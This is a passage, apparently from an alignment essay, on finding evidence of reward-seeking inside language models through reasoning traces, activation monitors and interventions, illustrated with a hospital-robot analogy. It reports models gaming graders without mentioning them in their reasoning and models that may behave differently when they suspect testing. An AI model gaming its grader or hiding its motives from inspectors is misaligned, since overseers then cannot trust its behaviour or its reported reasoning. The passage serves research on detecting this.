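### Evidence from inside the model

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it helps an inspector but misses some cases. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they must have taken some of those actions without mentioning the grader in their reasoning.

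Examining the network's internal activity can reveal more. Højmark and colleagues review two results that Anthropic has reported. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. Researchers also found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in. When they altered the model's activity to counteract its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

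The intervention on Fable 5 is better evidence about motives than the monitor's readings. Robot A may well represent how noisy the ward is, if only to locate patients, so finding a representation of noise in a robot would not identify it as B. If an inspector suppresses that representation and the robot stops sedating people, noise helped produce the choice. The inspector is again changing one thing and watching the behaviour, but inside the agent instead of on the ward. As with the C-4 prompt, the change may do more than the inspector intended. The numbers labelled "noise" might also carry information about pain, in which case suppressing them would stop robot A from sedating people too.

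Internal evidence could be most useful when an agent suspects it is being tested. If an inspector could find and suppress the robot's representation of being tested, they could repeat the scene with the singing patient. If the robot waited before but now sedates the patient, it probably waited because it thought it was being tested. To rule out general confusion as the cause of the change, the inspector would also have to suppress an unrelated representation of similar strength and check that the robot still waits.
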